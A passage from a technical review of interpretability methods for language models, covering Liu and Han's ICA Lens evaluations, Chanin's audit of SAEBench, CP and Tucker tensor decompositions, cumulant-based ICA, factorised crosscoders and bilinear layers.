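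Convergence is also not evidence that the components are real. Nine layers passed with only 1,000 activations for 768 dimensions. With so few samples, many directions look non-Gaussian by chance, and FastICA can converge on them. Neither acceptance rule checks whether a second run on different activations finds the same components, which would be a better test.

Row normalisation also conflicts with ICA's assumption that the sources are independent. If h = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + …, then h̃ has the same directions aᵢ but the scores sᵢ/‖h‖. These scores share the factor 1/‖h‖, which depends on every source, so they are no longer independent even if the original ones were. This matters less if one reads the components only as directions with heavy-tailed scores.

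When a layer passes only with fewer than d components, whitening keeps fewer dimensions and discards anything outside them. The matrix of reading vectors then has no inverse, so Liu and Han use a pseudoinverse to get the writing vectors. One can still read the remaining components' scores but can't rebuild the full activation from them.

### Kurtosis and context

Liu and Han checked the fits by comparing, in every layer, the excess kurtosis of their ICA components, the directions of public SAEs, and 32,768 random directions. The random directions were close to Gaussian, the SAE directions had clearly heavier tails, and the ICA components had the heaviest in all three models.

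ICA is expected to rank first because it searches for non-Gaussian directions. The comparison also slightly favours ICA, because Liu and Han measured scores along ICA's reading vectors but along the SAE's writing vectors. When directions are not orthogonal, taking an inner product with a writing vector picks up interference from other features, which makes the scores more Gaussian. The SAE result is more informative because SAEs are not trained to find heavy tails, yet their directions have them. This supports the idea that the two methods look for related structure.

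A heavy-tailed component could respond to a single word or to something broader, such as the topic of a document. To tell these apart, Liu and Han introduced the effective receptive field (ERF), which measures how much preceding text a component needs. They collect the tokens on which the component scores most strongly, typically about 20. For each one, they give the model only the last k tokens of the text, ending at that token, and increase k from 1 to 11. They record the smallest k at which the component is again among the 15 strongest on that token, with the same sign. If this never happens, they record 11. The ERF is the average of the recorded values.

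A component for the word "after" in the first layer of GPT-2 Small has an ERF of 1.0, because the word alone activates it. A component in layer 8 that responds when an earlier section header is repeated has an ERF of 7.7. Most components in early layers have a small ERF, although some depend on context. Components with the largest ERFs are often most common in the middle layers, but many components in the late layers still need only one token.

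ERF and excess kurtosis have a negative rank correlation in all three models, between −0.41 and −0.50. The component for "after" has an excess kurtosis of 298, compared with 23 for the component for repeated headers. Liu and Han suggest that this correlation explains why earlier work found heavy-tailed features easier to interpret, since they tend to respond to a particular word or phrase, which is obvious from a list of top examples. The correlation also suggests that ICA is biased, because a search for the heaviest tails will favour detectors of single words over features of the wider context, which researchers often want to know about. The correlation is moderate, so ICA still finds both kinds of feature.

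### Labelling the components by hand

Liu and Han then tested whether people can interpret the components. They drew 50 converged components at random from each model, and expert annotators labelled each one's strongest-scoring end. The annotators looked at top examples, wrote sentences that should or should not activate the component, and revised the label until it fitted.

| Model | High confidence | Medium | Low | Unclear |
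|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 44 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 40 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 127 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

Of the 150 components, 54 responded mainly to particular words and 33 to short phrases. Others responded to something broader, such as one in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small labeled "gaming language". It scored 21.5 on a sentence advising when to fight a dragon and 0.2 on a sentence with the same structure about leaving before dinner.

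A second expert checked the 127 high-confidence labels. For each label, the expert wrote new pairs of sentences, one that should activate the component and one that should not, and rated the support for the label from 0 to 10. The expert judged 121 labels to be supported and the other 6 partly supported. Many labels also became narrower. For example, the component labelled "Scientific research, citation" turned out to respond to the full stop after the title in a scientific reference.

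The paired sentences are a good test of whether a label fits its component, but neither audit had annotators label random directions, PCA components or SAE features under the same procedure as a control. We therefore don't know how much of the 85% rate of high-confidence labels is due to ICA. People are good at finding patterns in lists of examples, and an annotator who is allowed to revise a label until it fits will often find one that does. The auditor also saw the original label, and the set included no deliberately wrong labels to test whether the procedure would reject them.

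In the earlier test on word embeddings, Musil and Mareček's annotators beat guessing by 22 percentage points on ICA components and by 11 points on the control, the original dimensions, which nobody had chosen for their meaning, so half of ICA's apparent success was available without ICA. The problem may be worse for SAEs. Chanin (2026) cites a study in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* in which random features matched trained SAEs on automated interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing.

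Liu and Han's full list of labels contains a partial substitute for a control. Ten of the 150 components had an excess kurtosis below 1.5, which makes them nearly Gaussian, like random directions. The annotators gave one of these ten a high-confidence label, gave three low-confidence labels, and found no clear label for the other six. They gave high-confidence labels to 126 of the remaining 140. So the annotators did not confidently label everything they saw. But ten components is a small sample, and the annotators could see each component's kurtosis while they worked.

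Liu and Han also used the labels to follow individual words through the model. In one short story, "bank" appears four times, twice meaning a financial institution and twice meaning the edge of a river. All four start with the same embedding. By layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, the first "bank" has strong scores on components for finance and buildings, while the "grassy bank" has its strongest score on a component for water. The last "bank" means the river's edge but still activates finance components. The text up to that point is only "first a bank with counters, accounts, and vaults, then a bank", and the words "of earth" come later. These examples show how an analyst might use ICA, but Liu and Han chose them as illustrations, so they are weak evidence of how often such readings succeed.

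### Sparse probing

Human labels are subjective, so Liu and Han also ran two tests from SAEBench, the standard test suite for SAEs. The first is sparse probing, which measures whether a method concentrates the information about a concept in a few components. Suppose that the concept is "world news" in a collection of news articles. The test proceeds as follows:

1. Run the model on each article and average every component's score over the tokens.
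2. Rank the components by how much their average differs between world news and other articles in the training set.
3. Train a linear classifier on the k highest-ranked components only, and measure its accuracy on new articles.

ICA scores can be positive or negative, while SAE scores are never negative, so Liu and Han split each ICA component into two, one for its positive scores and one for its negative scores. They did the same for PCA. They averaged the results over eight datasets and two layers of each model.

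ICA's accuracy was close to that of the public SAEs in all three models, and consistently higher than that of PCA and of ITDA, a form of dictionary learning that needs less compute. PCA and ICA use the same activations and can span the same space, so the difference in their accuracy again comes from which directions they choose. This is the clearest evidence from ICA Lens that non-Gaussianity is a better guide to meaningful directions than variance.

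Liu and Han found that ICA did better than smaller SAE dictionaries, though they could only make this comparison on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. They tested smaller dictionaries because ICA's small number of components might have given it an advantage. An SAE with tens of thousands of directions can divide a concept among many of them, and then no small selection captures all of it. For the comparison, they used Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of increasing size, so that a researcher can use a smaller one on its own.

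Matching an SAE on this kind of task is also a modest achievement because, according to Chanin, earlier work found that classifiers built on SAE features do worse than ordinary logistic regression, even when training data are scarce or the labels contain errors. Neither ICA nor an SAE is the obvious tool for a researcher who already has labelled examples of a concept, but both have the advantage that they can suggest concepts nobody thought to label.

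### Targeted probe perturbation

Sparse probing shows that a component carries information, but not that one can remove a concept by removing the component. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests this with a set of classifiers, called probes, one for each class in a dataset. For a target class such as world news, the test picks the N features most associated with that class, sets their scores to zero and rebuilds the activation. It then measures how much each probe suffers:

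TPP = (damage to the target class's probe) − (average damage to the other probes).

A high score means that the N features affect the target class and little else. The test measures the probes' predictions, not the model's output, so it does not show whether the model uses the features.

On this test, Liu and Han compared ICA only with the public SAEs. ICA scored higher in all three models when N was small or moderate. As N grew, the SAEs matched it and in some cases scored higher.

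The difference in size between the two dictionaries explains much of this pattern. After the split by sign, a full ICA basis for GPT-2 Small has 1,536 features, so ablating 500 of them removes about a third of the basis and is bound to damage the other probes. For an SAE with 30,000 directions, 500 is less than 2%. At small N the size difference favors ICA, because one ICA component can carry a larger share of a concept than one SAE feature among many. Comparing the methods at equal N is fair for an analyst who wants to inspect only a few components, but it does not show that ICA separates concepts more cleanly when both methods remove the same amount of information.

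### How reliable the benchmark is

Chanin's audit of SAEBench appeared a month before ICA Lens and advises researchers to stop using TPP. It reports three problems.

TPP scores are noisy when N is small. Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. At N = 50, the scores averaged 0.094, with a standard deviation of 0.021. A difference between two single runs would have to reach 0.083, almost as much as the average score, to be reliable. At N = 500, the average was 0.345 and the standard deviation 0.010.

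The second problem is that TPP can fall as an SAE improves. Chanin trained four SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and tested each at 28 points during training. At N = 500, their TPP scores declined during training, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

The third problem is validity. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions. Each SAE can then be scored by pairing its directions with the true ones and averaging their cosines. The rank correlation between this score and TPP was −0.03 at N = 10, 0.46 at N = 100 and 0.60 at N = 500. A second score, based on whether features are active on the right inputs, correlated negatively with TPP at all three values of N.

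These findings weaken ICA's best benchmark result in particular, because ICA leads at small N, where TPP is noisiest and least related to the true directions. Noise alone probably does not explain the lead, since Liu and Han averaged over layers and datasets and saw the same pattern in three models. But averaging does not help if TPP measures the wrong thing. Liu and Han cite Chanin's audit and say they treat TPP as one diagnostic among several.

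Sparse probing did much better in the audit. On the artificial data, its correlation with the match to the true directions was between 0.48 and 0.87 for concepts that combine several features. It also had little noise. With five features, the accuracy of a single SAE varied by only about 0.003 between seeds. Its main weakness is that accuracy saturates. With 16 features, almost every SAE classified single known features with over 99% accuracy, although the average cosine with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Two methods can therefore have equally high accuracy even if one is better at finding the true directions, so ICA's near-tie with SAEs is only limited evidence that it finds them equally well.

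Chanin found that the most reliable test in the suite was a newer variant of sparse probing, which uses 113 datasets. Liu and Han used the older version. The audit also covered only SAEs, so a test that ranks SAEs correctly might still misrank an SAE against ICA. The two differ in size, sparsity and the sign of their scores, and any of these differences could affect results on a benchmark designed for SAEs.

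### Later work

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of ICA Lens. Liu and Han have released their fitted components, code and annotations, so it would take little computing power to run the newer version of sparse probing on the components or to repeat the labelling with random directions mixed in. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues leave open whether ICA is just a simple baseline or a method with substantial room for improvement.

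Liu and Han consider the limit of d components the main restriction and suggest overcomplete ICA as a next step, although it is difficult to estimate. They also note that they studied only the residual stream, which shows what information is present at a layer but not what the layer contributed. One could instead fit ICA to the updates from attention modules and MLPs, or fit a single set of components to several layers at once.

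## How tensor decomposition removes the rotation problem

ICA chooses a rotation from the shape of the score distributions. Tensor decomposition can instead use an extra index in the data, such as the layer. Suppose a researcher records the same tokens at several layers, which gives one activation matrix per layer. If the same directions appear in all the matrices but with different strengths, usually only one set of directions fits them all.

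### Tensors and the CP decomposition

A tensor is an array with three or more indices, each of which is called a mode. For example, the activations of 1,000 tokens at the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small form a 768 × 1,000 × 12 tensor, with modes for coordinate, token and layer. Fixing the layer leaves a matrix, called a slice of the tensor.

The simplest tensors are outer products of one vector per mode. The outer product of a, b and c has the entries a(i)b(j)c(l), so every slice is the same matrix abᵀ multiplied by a number c(l). Such a tensor has rank one. The CP decomposition (short for canonical polyadic) writes a tensor T as a sum of k rank-one terms:

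T(i, j, l) = a₁(i)b₁(j)c₁(l) + … + a_k(i)b_k(j)c_k(l).

In the GPT-2 example, a₁ would be a direction in activation space, b₁ its scores on the tokens, and c₁ its gain (strength) at each layer. The model is restrictive because only a component's gain can change between layers. *Statistical Neuroscience in the Single Trial Limit* (Williams and Linderman, 2021) discusses a similar pattern in brain recordings, where one factor scales the responses of a whole group of neurons up or down from trial to trial.

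The CP rank of a tensor is the smallest k for which the sum is exact. Matrix rank is defined the same way, with two vectors per term. A 3 × 3 matrix has rank at most 3, but a 3 × 3 × 3 tensor can have rank 5 (Sidiropoulos, De Lathauwer and colleagues, 2016, *Tensor Decomposition for Signal Processing and Machine Learning*). A CP decomposition can therefore have more directions than the activation has dimensions, unlike PCA or classical ICA.

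### Jennrich's method on two slices

Two small slices are enough to show how the third mode helps:

X₁ = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] and X₂ = [[2, 1], [0, 1]].

Each column is the two-dimensional activation of one token. The slices contain two components, with directions a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (1, 1). Only the first component is active on the first token, and only the second on the second token. The first component's gain rises from 1 in the first slice to 2 in the second, while the second component's gain stays at 1.

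In matrix form, each slice is X_l = A D_l Bᵀ, where the columns of A are the directions, the columns of B are the scores, and D_l is a diagonal matrix of gains. In this example, D₁ = diag(1, 1) and D₂ = diag(2, 1). The first slice alone cannot determine A, because of the rotation problem. PCA on both slices together, without centring, returns directions at 19 and 109 degrees to the horizontal axis, but the true directions are at 0 and 45 degrees.

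Robert Jennrich's method, which Richard Harshman reported in 1970, multiplies one slice by the inverse of the other so that the scores cancel:

X₂X₁⁻¹ = (A D₂ Bᵀ)(A D₁ Bᵀ)⁻¹ = A (D₂D₁⁻¹) A⁻¹.

The right-hand side is an eigendecomposition. The eigenvectors of X₂X₁⁻¹ are the columns of A, and the eigenvalues are the ratios of the gains. In the example,

X₂X₁⁻¹ = [[2, 1], [0, 1]] × [[1, −1], [0, 1]] = [[2, −1], [0, 1]].

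This matrix maps (1, 0) to (2, 0) and leaves (1, 1) unchanged. Its eigenvectors are therefore the true directions, with eigenvalues 2 and 1. The calculation did not require the directions to be orthogonal or the scores to be sparse, independent or non-Gaussian.

This argument assumes that the gain ratios differ. If the slices are proportional, say X₂ = 3X₁, then X₂X₁⁻¹ is three times the identity, so every vector is an eigenvector and the second slice adds no information. In a larger problem, two components with the same gain ratio share an eigenvalue, so any mixture of the two fits equally well. Sidiropoulos and colleagues note that the components with other eigenvalues remain unique.

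Almost proportional slices are also a problem when the data are noisy. Suppose the first gain rises only from 1 to 1.01, and a measurement error adds 0.01 to the lower-left entry of X₂. The estimate of the first direction moves from 0 to 45 degrees and coincides with the second direction. With the original gain of 2, the same error moves it by only 0.6 degrees. The extra mode is therefore most useful when the components vary along it in clearly different ways.

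### Why the Tucker decomposition keeps the freedom to rotate

The Tucker decomposition also fits a set of vectors to each mode, but it allows every combination of them:

T(i, j, l) = Σ G(p, q, r) u_p(i) v_q(j) w_r(l), summed over p, q and r.

The core tensor G holds the weight of each combination. A CP decomposition combines each direction only with the set of scores and the set of gains that have the same index, which is equivalent to having a core whose entries are zero unless p = q = r.

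Allowing a full core brings the rotation problem back. In the two-slice example, let R = [[1, 1], [1, −1]], so that the columns of AR are the sum and the difference of the true directions. The second slice is then

X₂ = (AR)(R⁻¹D₂R)(R⁻¹Bᵀ), with R⁻¹D₂R = [[1.5, 0.5], [0.5, 1.5]].

The middle matrix is not diagonal, so the mixed directions do not give a CP decomposition. They do give a valid Tucker decomposition, because the core can contain any numbers. More generally, multiplying the directions by any invertible matrix and the core by its inverse gives another valid Tucker decomposition.

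The Tucker decomposition therefore identifies the subspace that the directions span, but not the individual directions. Programs usually return orthogonal vectors by convention, as in PCA. Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, warn that neither these vectors nor the entries of the core have a direct interpretation.

One can use Tucker to compress a large tensor to a small core, apply CP to the core, and map the resulting directions back to the original space. Sidiropoulos and colleagues show that this gives the same components as CP on the full tensor if the compression is exact and the CP decomposition is unique.

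The block term decomposition is an intermediate option that writes a tensor as a sum of small Tucker terms. Under suitable conditions, it identifies a separate subspace for each term. This would suit circular features such as the days of the week.

### Kruskal's condition

Jennrich's method requires at least as many dimensions and tokens as components. In 1977 Joseph Kruskal proved a more general condition for uniqueness, based on what is now called the Kruskal rank. The Kruskal rank of a matrix is the largest number m such that every set of m columns is linearly independent. Ordinary rank requires only one such set. The columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 0) have rank 2 but Kruskal rank 1, because the first and third columns are parallel.

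Let A, B and C contain the directions, scores and gains of the k components. The decomposition is unique, apart from the order and scale of its components, if

kr(A) + kr(B) + kr(C) ≥ 2k + 2.

In the two-slice example, every Kruskal rank is 2, so the condition holds with equality (6 ≥ 6). If the slices are proportional, the two columns of C are parallel, so kr(C) falls to 1 and the condition fails.

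For the GPT-2 tensor, the condition guarantees a unique decomposition with up to 778 components if the factors have no special structure, slightly more than the 768 dimensions. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Sidiropoulos and colleagues show that, when there are at least as many tokens as components, the decomposition is unique for almost all choices of the factors up to (768 − 1)(12 − 1) = 8,437 components.

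Real features may well have special structure, though. Two features whose strengths grow in the same proportion from layer to layer have parallel columns in C, so CP cannot separate them, however many tokens one collects. The same problem arises when two features always occur together in the same proportion, because their columns in B are parallel. The theorem also assumes that the tensor is exactly a sum of k rank-one terms. If a feature's direction changes from layer to layer, CP may have to split it into several components, which may not be meaningful even if they are unique.

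Matrix factorisation needs an added constraint to be unique. For example, Williams and Linderman show a data matrix for which non-negative matrix factorisation, which requires all factors to be non-negative, has a unique solution, while PCA has the rotation problem.

### Alternating least squares

Noisy data rarely have an exact decomposition with a small k, so one looks for the components with the smallest total squared error. The usual algorithm is alternating least squares (ALS):

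1. Choose k and starting values for A, B and C.
2. Hold B and C fixed and find the best A, which is an ordinary linear regression.
3. Do the same for B and then for C.
4. Repeat until the error stops falling.

Each update takes roughly k multiplications per entry of the tensor. For the GPT-2 tensor and 100 components, that is about a billion multiplications, which a modern processor can do in a second or less.

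The error never rises during ALS, but the algorithm can still stop at a poor solution. Each factor is easy to solve for when the other two are fixed, but solving for all three together is hard, and different starting values can lead to different local minima. Sidiropoulos and colleagues note that plain ALS may not even converge to a point where the gradient is zero. Researchers therefore usually run ALS from many starting values and compare the results. Jennrich's method, applied to two random combinations of the slices, can also supply a good starting point.

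Choosing k is harder in CP than in PCA. PCA finds its components one at a time, and the first ten stay the same if one later computes twenty. CP components cannot in general be found this way, so changing k can change all of them. Anandkumar, Ge and colleagues (2012) point out in *Tensor Decompositions for Learning Latent Variable Models* that subtracting a tensor's best rank-one approximation can even increase the rank of what remains. If k is too small, the model cannot fit all the structure in the data, and if it is too large, the components may no longer be unique.

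One also cannot simply compute the right k, because finding the rank of a tensor is NP-hard, and no efficient general algorithm is known or expected. Sidiropoulos and colleagues reported in 2016 that the rank of one well-known 9 × 9 × 9 tensor was known only to be between 19 and 23. In data analysis, the exact rank matters less, since noise raises it far above the number of meaningful components. But estimating that number still involves trial and error.

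Another problem is that a best approximation may not exist. Let u and v be perpendicular unit vectors, and consider the tensor

T = u⊗u⊗v + u⊗v⊗u + v⊗u⊗u,

where ⊗ is the outer product. T has rank 3, but the following sum of two rank-one terms comes as close to it as one likes when n is large:

n (u + v/n)⊗(u + v/n)⊗(u + v/n) − n u⊗u⊗u.

At n = 100, the relative error is 1%. The two terms each have size about 100, while T has size only 1.7, so the terms almost entirely cancel. A larger n always gives a better fit, so an algorithm with k = 2 will keep increasing both components without reaching an optimum. Tarasov and colleagues note that the tensors without a best approximation fill a region of positive volume, so the problem is not confined to rare special cases.

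The reconstruction error alone does not reveal this failure. The two components point in almost the same direction, with opposite signs, and neither can be interpreted without the other. Requiring the factors to be orthogonal or non-negative prevents the cancellation, as does penalizing their size. However, Sidiropoulos and colleagues caution that a penalty without good justification can produce artificial results.

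### ICA as a CP decomposition

A single matrix of activations has only two modes, but its higher-order statistics have more. The fourth-order cumulant tensor M of a centred activation x has four modes, each of length d:

M(i, j, l, m) = E[xᵢxⱼxₗxₘ] − E[xᵢxⱼ]E[xₗxₘ] − E[xᵢxₗ]E[xⱼxₘ] − E[xᵢxₘ]E[xⱼxₗ].

The three subtracted products add up to what the first term would be for a Gaussian with the same covariance, so M is zero for Gaussian data.

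Now suppose that x = As, with independent sources of variance one. In the cumulant tensor of the sources themselves, every entry with two different indices is zero. For example, the entry (1, 1, 2, 2) is E[s₁²s₂²] − E[s₁²]E[s₂²] = 1 − 1 = 0, since the other products vanish. The entry (i, i, i, i) is the excess kurtosis κᵢ. Since x is a linear function of s, its cumulant tensor is

M = Σ κᵢ aᵢ⊗aᵢ⊗aᵢ⊗aᵢ.

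This is a CP decomposition in which each term has the same vector in all four modes, and these vectors are the directions that ICA estimates. The formula still holds if x includes independent Gaussian noise, because the noise contributes nothing to M.

After whitening, the aᵢ are orthonormal, and the fourth-order sum can distinguish between rotations that leave the covariance unchanged. *Beyond independent component analysis* states that this sum determines the directions if and only if at most one κᵢ is zero. This condition is stricter than the rule of at most one Gaussian source, because a non-Gaussian source can also have an excess kurtosis of zero.

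Multiplying M by a unit vector w in all four modes gives Σ κᵢ(aᵢᵀw)⁴, which is the excess kurtosis of the projection onto w. Multiplying in only three modes gives a vector, and rescaling it to length one gives an update called the tensor power method:

w⁺ = Σ κᵢ (aᵢᵀw)³ aᵢ, then w = w⁺/‖w⁺‖.

Cubing quickly makes the largest term dominate. With two sources of equal kurtosis, a w that starts 30 degrees from one of them is 11 degrees away after one update and 0.4 degrees away after two. For whitened data, this update is the same as FastICA with kurtosis as its measure of non-Gaussianity.

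Jennrich's method also applies to M. Anandkumar and colleagues show that multiplying M by vectors u and v in two of its modes gives a matrix of the form ADAᵀ, where D is diagonal, so two choices of u and v give the two slices the method needs. JADE, an algorithm published by Cardoso and Souloumiac in 1993, uses many such slices, computed from whitened data, and looks for one rotation that makes them all as close to diagonal as possible. Using many slices makes it less sensitive to noise than using two.

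One can relax the assumption of independence to pairwise mean independence, under which only the tensor entries of the form (i, j, j, j) have to be zero. *Beyond independent component analysis* proves that the fourth-order tensor then determines the directions if and only if all the κᵢ differ. If mean independence is dropped for even one ordered pair of sources, the directions are generally no longer unique. In the paper's simulations, requiring full independence sometimes made the estimates worse.

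### More sources than dimensions

A CP decomposition does not need orthogonal vectors, so the cumulant tensor can also identify overcomplete sets of directions. The four-mode version of Kruskal's condition allows up to 2d − 2 sources if every set of d directions is linearly independent. Wang and Seigal prove a higher limit of d(d − 1)/2 sources for mixing matrices without special structure, provided at most one source is Gaussian. For GPT-2 Small, that is 294,528 directions, more than many SAEs have.

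One Gaussian source does not prevent recovery of the directions in the classical case, but it can in an overcomplete one. In an example from Wang and Seigal, three sources have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) in a plane, and the third is Gaussian. A different set of sources, with (1, 2) in place of (1, 1), can produce data with the same distribution. If none of the sources is Gaussian, the full distribution determines the directions as long as no two are parallel. The fourth-order tensor alone may not determine them, as with five equal sources whose directions are arranged in a pentagon.

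JADE can find at most d sources, because it relies on whitening and a rotation. The power method of Anandkumar and colleagues has the same limit, because it is designed for orthogonal components. For the overcomplete case, where there are more than d sources, they credit Cardoso (1991) and De Lathauwer and colleagues (2007) with a technique that rearranges M into a d² × d² matrix and uses its eigenvectors.

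### Memory and samples at large widths

The number of entries in a tensor grows exponentially with the number of modes, which *Tensor Networks Meet Neural Networks* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) calls the curse of dimensionality. For a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, at four bytes per entry, the covariance matrix takes 64 mebibytes and the fourth-order cumulant tensor takes one pebibyte. Storing each repeated entry only once reduces the tensor to about 47 terabytes, which is still impractical.

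Classical ICA avoids this cost because the power method never needs the whole tensor. For whitened data, each update is

w⁺ = E[x̃(wᵀx̃)³] − 3w,

which one can compute in a single pass over the activations. Anandkumar and colleagues note that the time for such operations grows only linearly with the dimension and the amount of data. The overcomplete technique, in contrast, normally needs the full d² × d² matrix.

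Estimating the tensor accurately would also take a lot of data. Suppose a 4,096-dimensional layer has 4,096 independent sources with an excess kurtosis of 7, and a researcher whitens a million activations. The sampling error in a typical entry of M is about 0.001, but M has 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries. The size of the errors, measured as the square root of their summed squares, is about 17,000, compared with about 450 for the true tensor. Reducing the errors to the size of the true tensor would take about 1.4 billion activations. Real activations would probably require a larger sample because of their extreme tokens.

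One can find the directions without accurately estimating every entry. *Max vs Min* (2014) presents an efficient ICA algorithm for sources with non-zero excess kurtosis, and the number of samples it needs grows only slightly faster than the dimension. Millions of samples might therefore be enough for classical ICA at a width of 4,096, although the result leaves out constant factors that could be large.

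For overcomplete ICA, one could first compress the activations to a smaller subspace. With 100 dimensions, the tensor takes only 400 megabytes, and Wang and Seigal's limit allows up to 4,950 directions. But the compression discards any feature outside the subspace. The limit also assumes exact cumulants, and sampling error could easily make many directions impossible to tell apart when there are thousands of them in 100 dimensions.

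## Tensor decompositions of transformer activations and weights

Researchers can get a tensor from a transformer either by stacking activations recorded at several layers or by using the weights of layers that multiply their inputs together. Almost nobody has applied CP decomposition directly to recorded activations, and most published work concerns weights or variants of the sparse autoencoder.

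### Activation tensors

An analyst could interpret a CP component of a dimension × token × layer tensor much like an ICA component, by looking at the tokens with the highest scores. The component's gain at each layer would also show where in the model the feature appears and fades. This interpretation assumes that the feature has the same direction in every layer.

The residual stream gives that assumption some support, because a vector that layer 3 adds to it is still present at layer 9 unless a later module cancels it. *fmxcoders* (Demou, Koromilas et al., 2026) cites SAE studies in which features keep nearly the same direction across many consecutive layers.

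But CP cannot distinguish features written by the same layer if later layers leave them unchanged. For example, every feature written by layer 3 would then have a gain of 0 before that layer and 1 from there on, and CP cannot separate components with proportional gains. It could recover only the total that each layer wrote, which is easier to get by subtracting consecutive activations.

Neuroscientists call this use of CP "tensor component analysis", after a 2018 paper by Alex Williams and colleagues. They record many neurons over repeated trials of a task, which gives a neuron × time × trial tensor. Each component is a group of neurons with a time course within each trial and a strength that varies from trial to trial. This works best when the trials are aligned, so that the tenth time step means roughly the same thing in all of them. Texts are not aligned, since the tenth token may be a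 verb in one prompt and a comma in another. A tensor with token position as a mode therefore makes sense mainly for prompts that follow a common template. Treating every token as a separate sample, with the layer as the third mode, avoids the problem.

Direct tensor decompositions of language-model activations are very rare. An August 2026 survey by Tarasov and colleagues discusses three substantive works on interpretability with tensors, none of which applies CP or Tucker to recorded activations. The only clear example seems to be *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026), which applies CP to a prompt × position × dimension tensor at each layer and uses the prompt scores to train a classifier, but doesn't interpret the directions. It is still unknown whether CP finds directions in a transformer that people can name.

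### Factorised crosscoders

A crosscoder avoids the assumption of a fixed direction. It is a sparse autoencoder that reads several layers and rebuilds all of them from one shared list of scores f:

f = σ(E₁ᵀh₁ + … + E_Lᵀh_L + b), ĥ_ℓ = D_ℓ f + b_ℓ.

Each feature has its own encoder and decoder direction at every layer, so it can change direction as it passes through the model. Nothing forces it to use more than one layer, though. To measure this, Demou and colleagues set the activation at one layer to zero and record the average relative change S_ℓ in the feature's score. They then define functional coherence as

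(S₁ + … + S_L) / max S_ℓ.

With eight layers, this ratio is 1 if a feature depends on a single layer and 8 if it depends on all of them equally. It averaged about 2 for standard crosscoders, but was above 7 when computed from the lengths of the decoder vectors. A feature can therefore have large decoder weights at every layer and still take nearly all its information from one or two.

Demou and colleagues tried to fix this by factorising the weights. Stacking the encoder matrices gives a tensor with modes for coordinate, feature and layer, and in the CP version its entries are

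E(j, i, ℓ) = Σ_r a_r(j) b_r(i) c_r(ℓ).

The decoder has a separate factorisation of the same form. All features share the directions a_r and the layer patterns c_r, and feature i combines them with its own weights b_r(i). A CP term is therefore a building block, and each feature may use thousands of them. The analyst looks only at the features, so interpreting the result does not rely on the uniqueness of CP.

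Their main version uses a tensor ring instead, in which every entry is the trace of a product of three small matrices, one for the coordinate, one for the feature and one for the layer. This lets the layer pattern vary more from feature to feature. It also brings back a version of the rotation problem, because inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between neighbouring factors leaves the product unchanged. Hamreras, Singh and Orus (2025), in *Position*, describe the same freedom in related tensor networks, but still think the networks' internal spaces could help with interpretability.

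The second change is to the training. For each token, Demou and colleagues hide each layer's activation from the encoder with 5% probability, but still require the crosscoder to reconstruct it. A feature that relies on a single layer then fails whenever that layer is hidden.

They trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on eight middle layers of four models, and chose the size of the factors so that the factorised and standard versions had about the same number of parameters. The table gives two numbers for each method. The first is the F1 score, in percent, of a classifier that uses only the best feature, averaged over six tasks such as recognising languages and professions. The second is the mean squared reconstruction error, which is comparable only within a row.

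| Model | SAE | Standard crosscoder | Factorised | Factorised, with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 / 0.53 | 67.6 / 0.64 | 78.3 / 0.32 | 73.5 / 0.33 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 / 0.03 | 47.4 / 0.05 | 74.3 / 0.03 | 68.1 / 0.03 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 / 0.22 | 47.0 / 0.31 | 78.4 / 0.22 | 71.2 / 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 / 1.58 | 51.2 / 3.29 | 81.9 / 2.03 | 73.0 / 2.07 |

The large improvement over standard crosscoders probably does not come from features that span more layers, because factorisation alone gives the best F1 scores and leaves functional coherence at about 2. Adding masking roughly doubles coherence but lowers F1 by 5 to 9 points. Masking a standard crosscoder did not raise its coherence, so features that depend on several layers require both changes.

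Low rank does not explain the improvement either. The CP version for GPT-2 Small has 5,866 terms, and 768 × 8 = 6,144 terms are enough to represent any tensor of that shape exactly, so the factorisation barely restricts which tensors it can represent. When Demou and colleagues cut the rank to an eighth of its original value on Pythia-410M, reconstruction and probing results got worse, while coherence barely changed.

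Every factorised crosscoder is also a standard crosscoder, so the standard version could in principle have reached the same reconstruction error. Its error was much higher, which suggests that its training went badly. All the variants used the same optimiser settings, with one run each, and better settings for the standard crosscoder might close part of the gap.

The comparison with SAEs has another weakness. The SAE results are identical to those in *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026), which come from SAEs trained on a single layer. For Gemma 2 2B that was layer 19, while the crosscoders read layers 9 to 16. If these are the same SAEs, the reconstruction errors in the last row were measured on different activations.

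Demou and colleagues also asked GPT-4o-mini to judge each feature from its top tokens. On Gemma 2 2B, it rated 3,319 features of the factorised, masked crosscoder as clearly about a concept, compared with 405 for the standard one. Features with high functional coherence responded, for example, to verbs of advocacy or the names of US states and cities, while those with low coherence responded to digits or closing brackets. They warn that the judge does not always reliably distinguish a shared meaning from a shared grammatical role. Even with this generous count, about four fifths of the features did not qualify as concepts.

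### Bilinear layers

To get a tensor from the weights, one needs a layer whose output is a product of its inputs. The MLPs in many current models come close. They are gated linear units, which compute

P((Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx)),

where x is the layer's input, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and σ is a nonlinear function. A bilinear layer leaves out σ. Lee Sharkey suggested in 2023 that such layers would be easier to interpret, and a method based on eigenvectors followed in *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024).

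Without σ, hidden neuron a computes (w_aᵀx)(v_aᵀx), where w_a and v_a are rows of W and V. Multiplying this out and applying P gives

output(o) = Σ B(o, i, j) x(i) x(j), with B(o, i, j) = Σ_a P(o, a) W(a, i) V(a, j).

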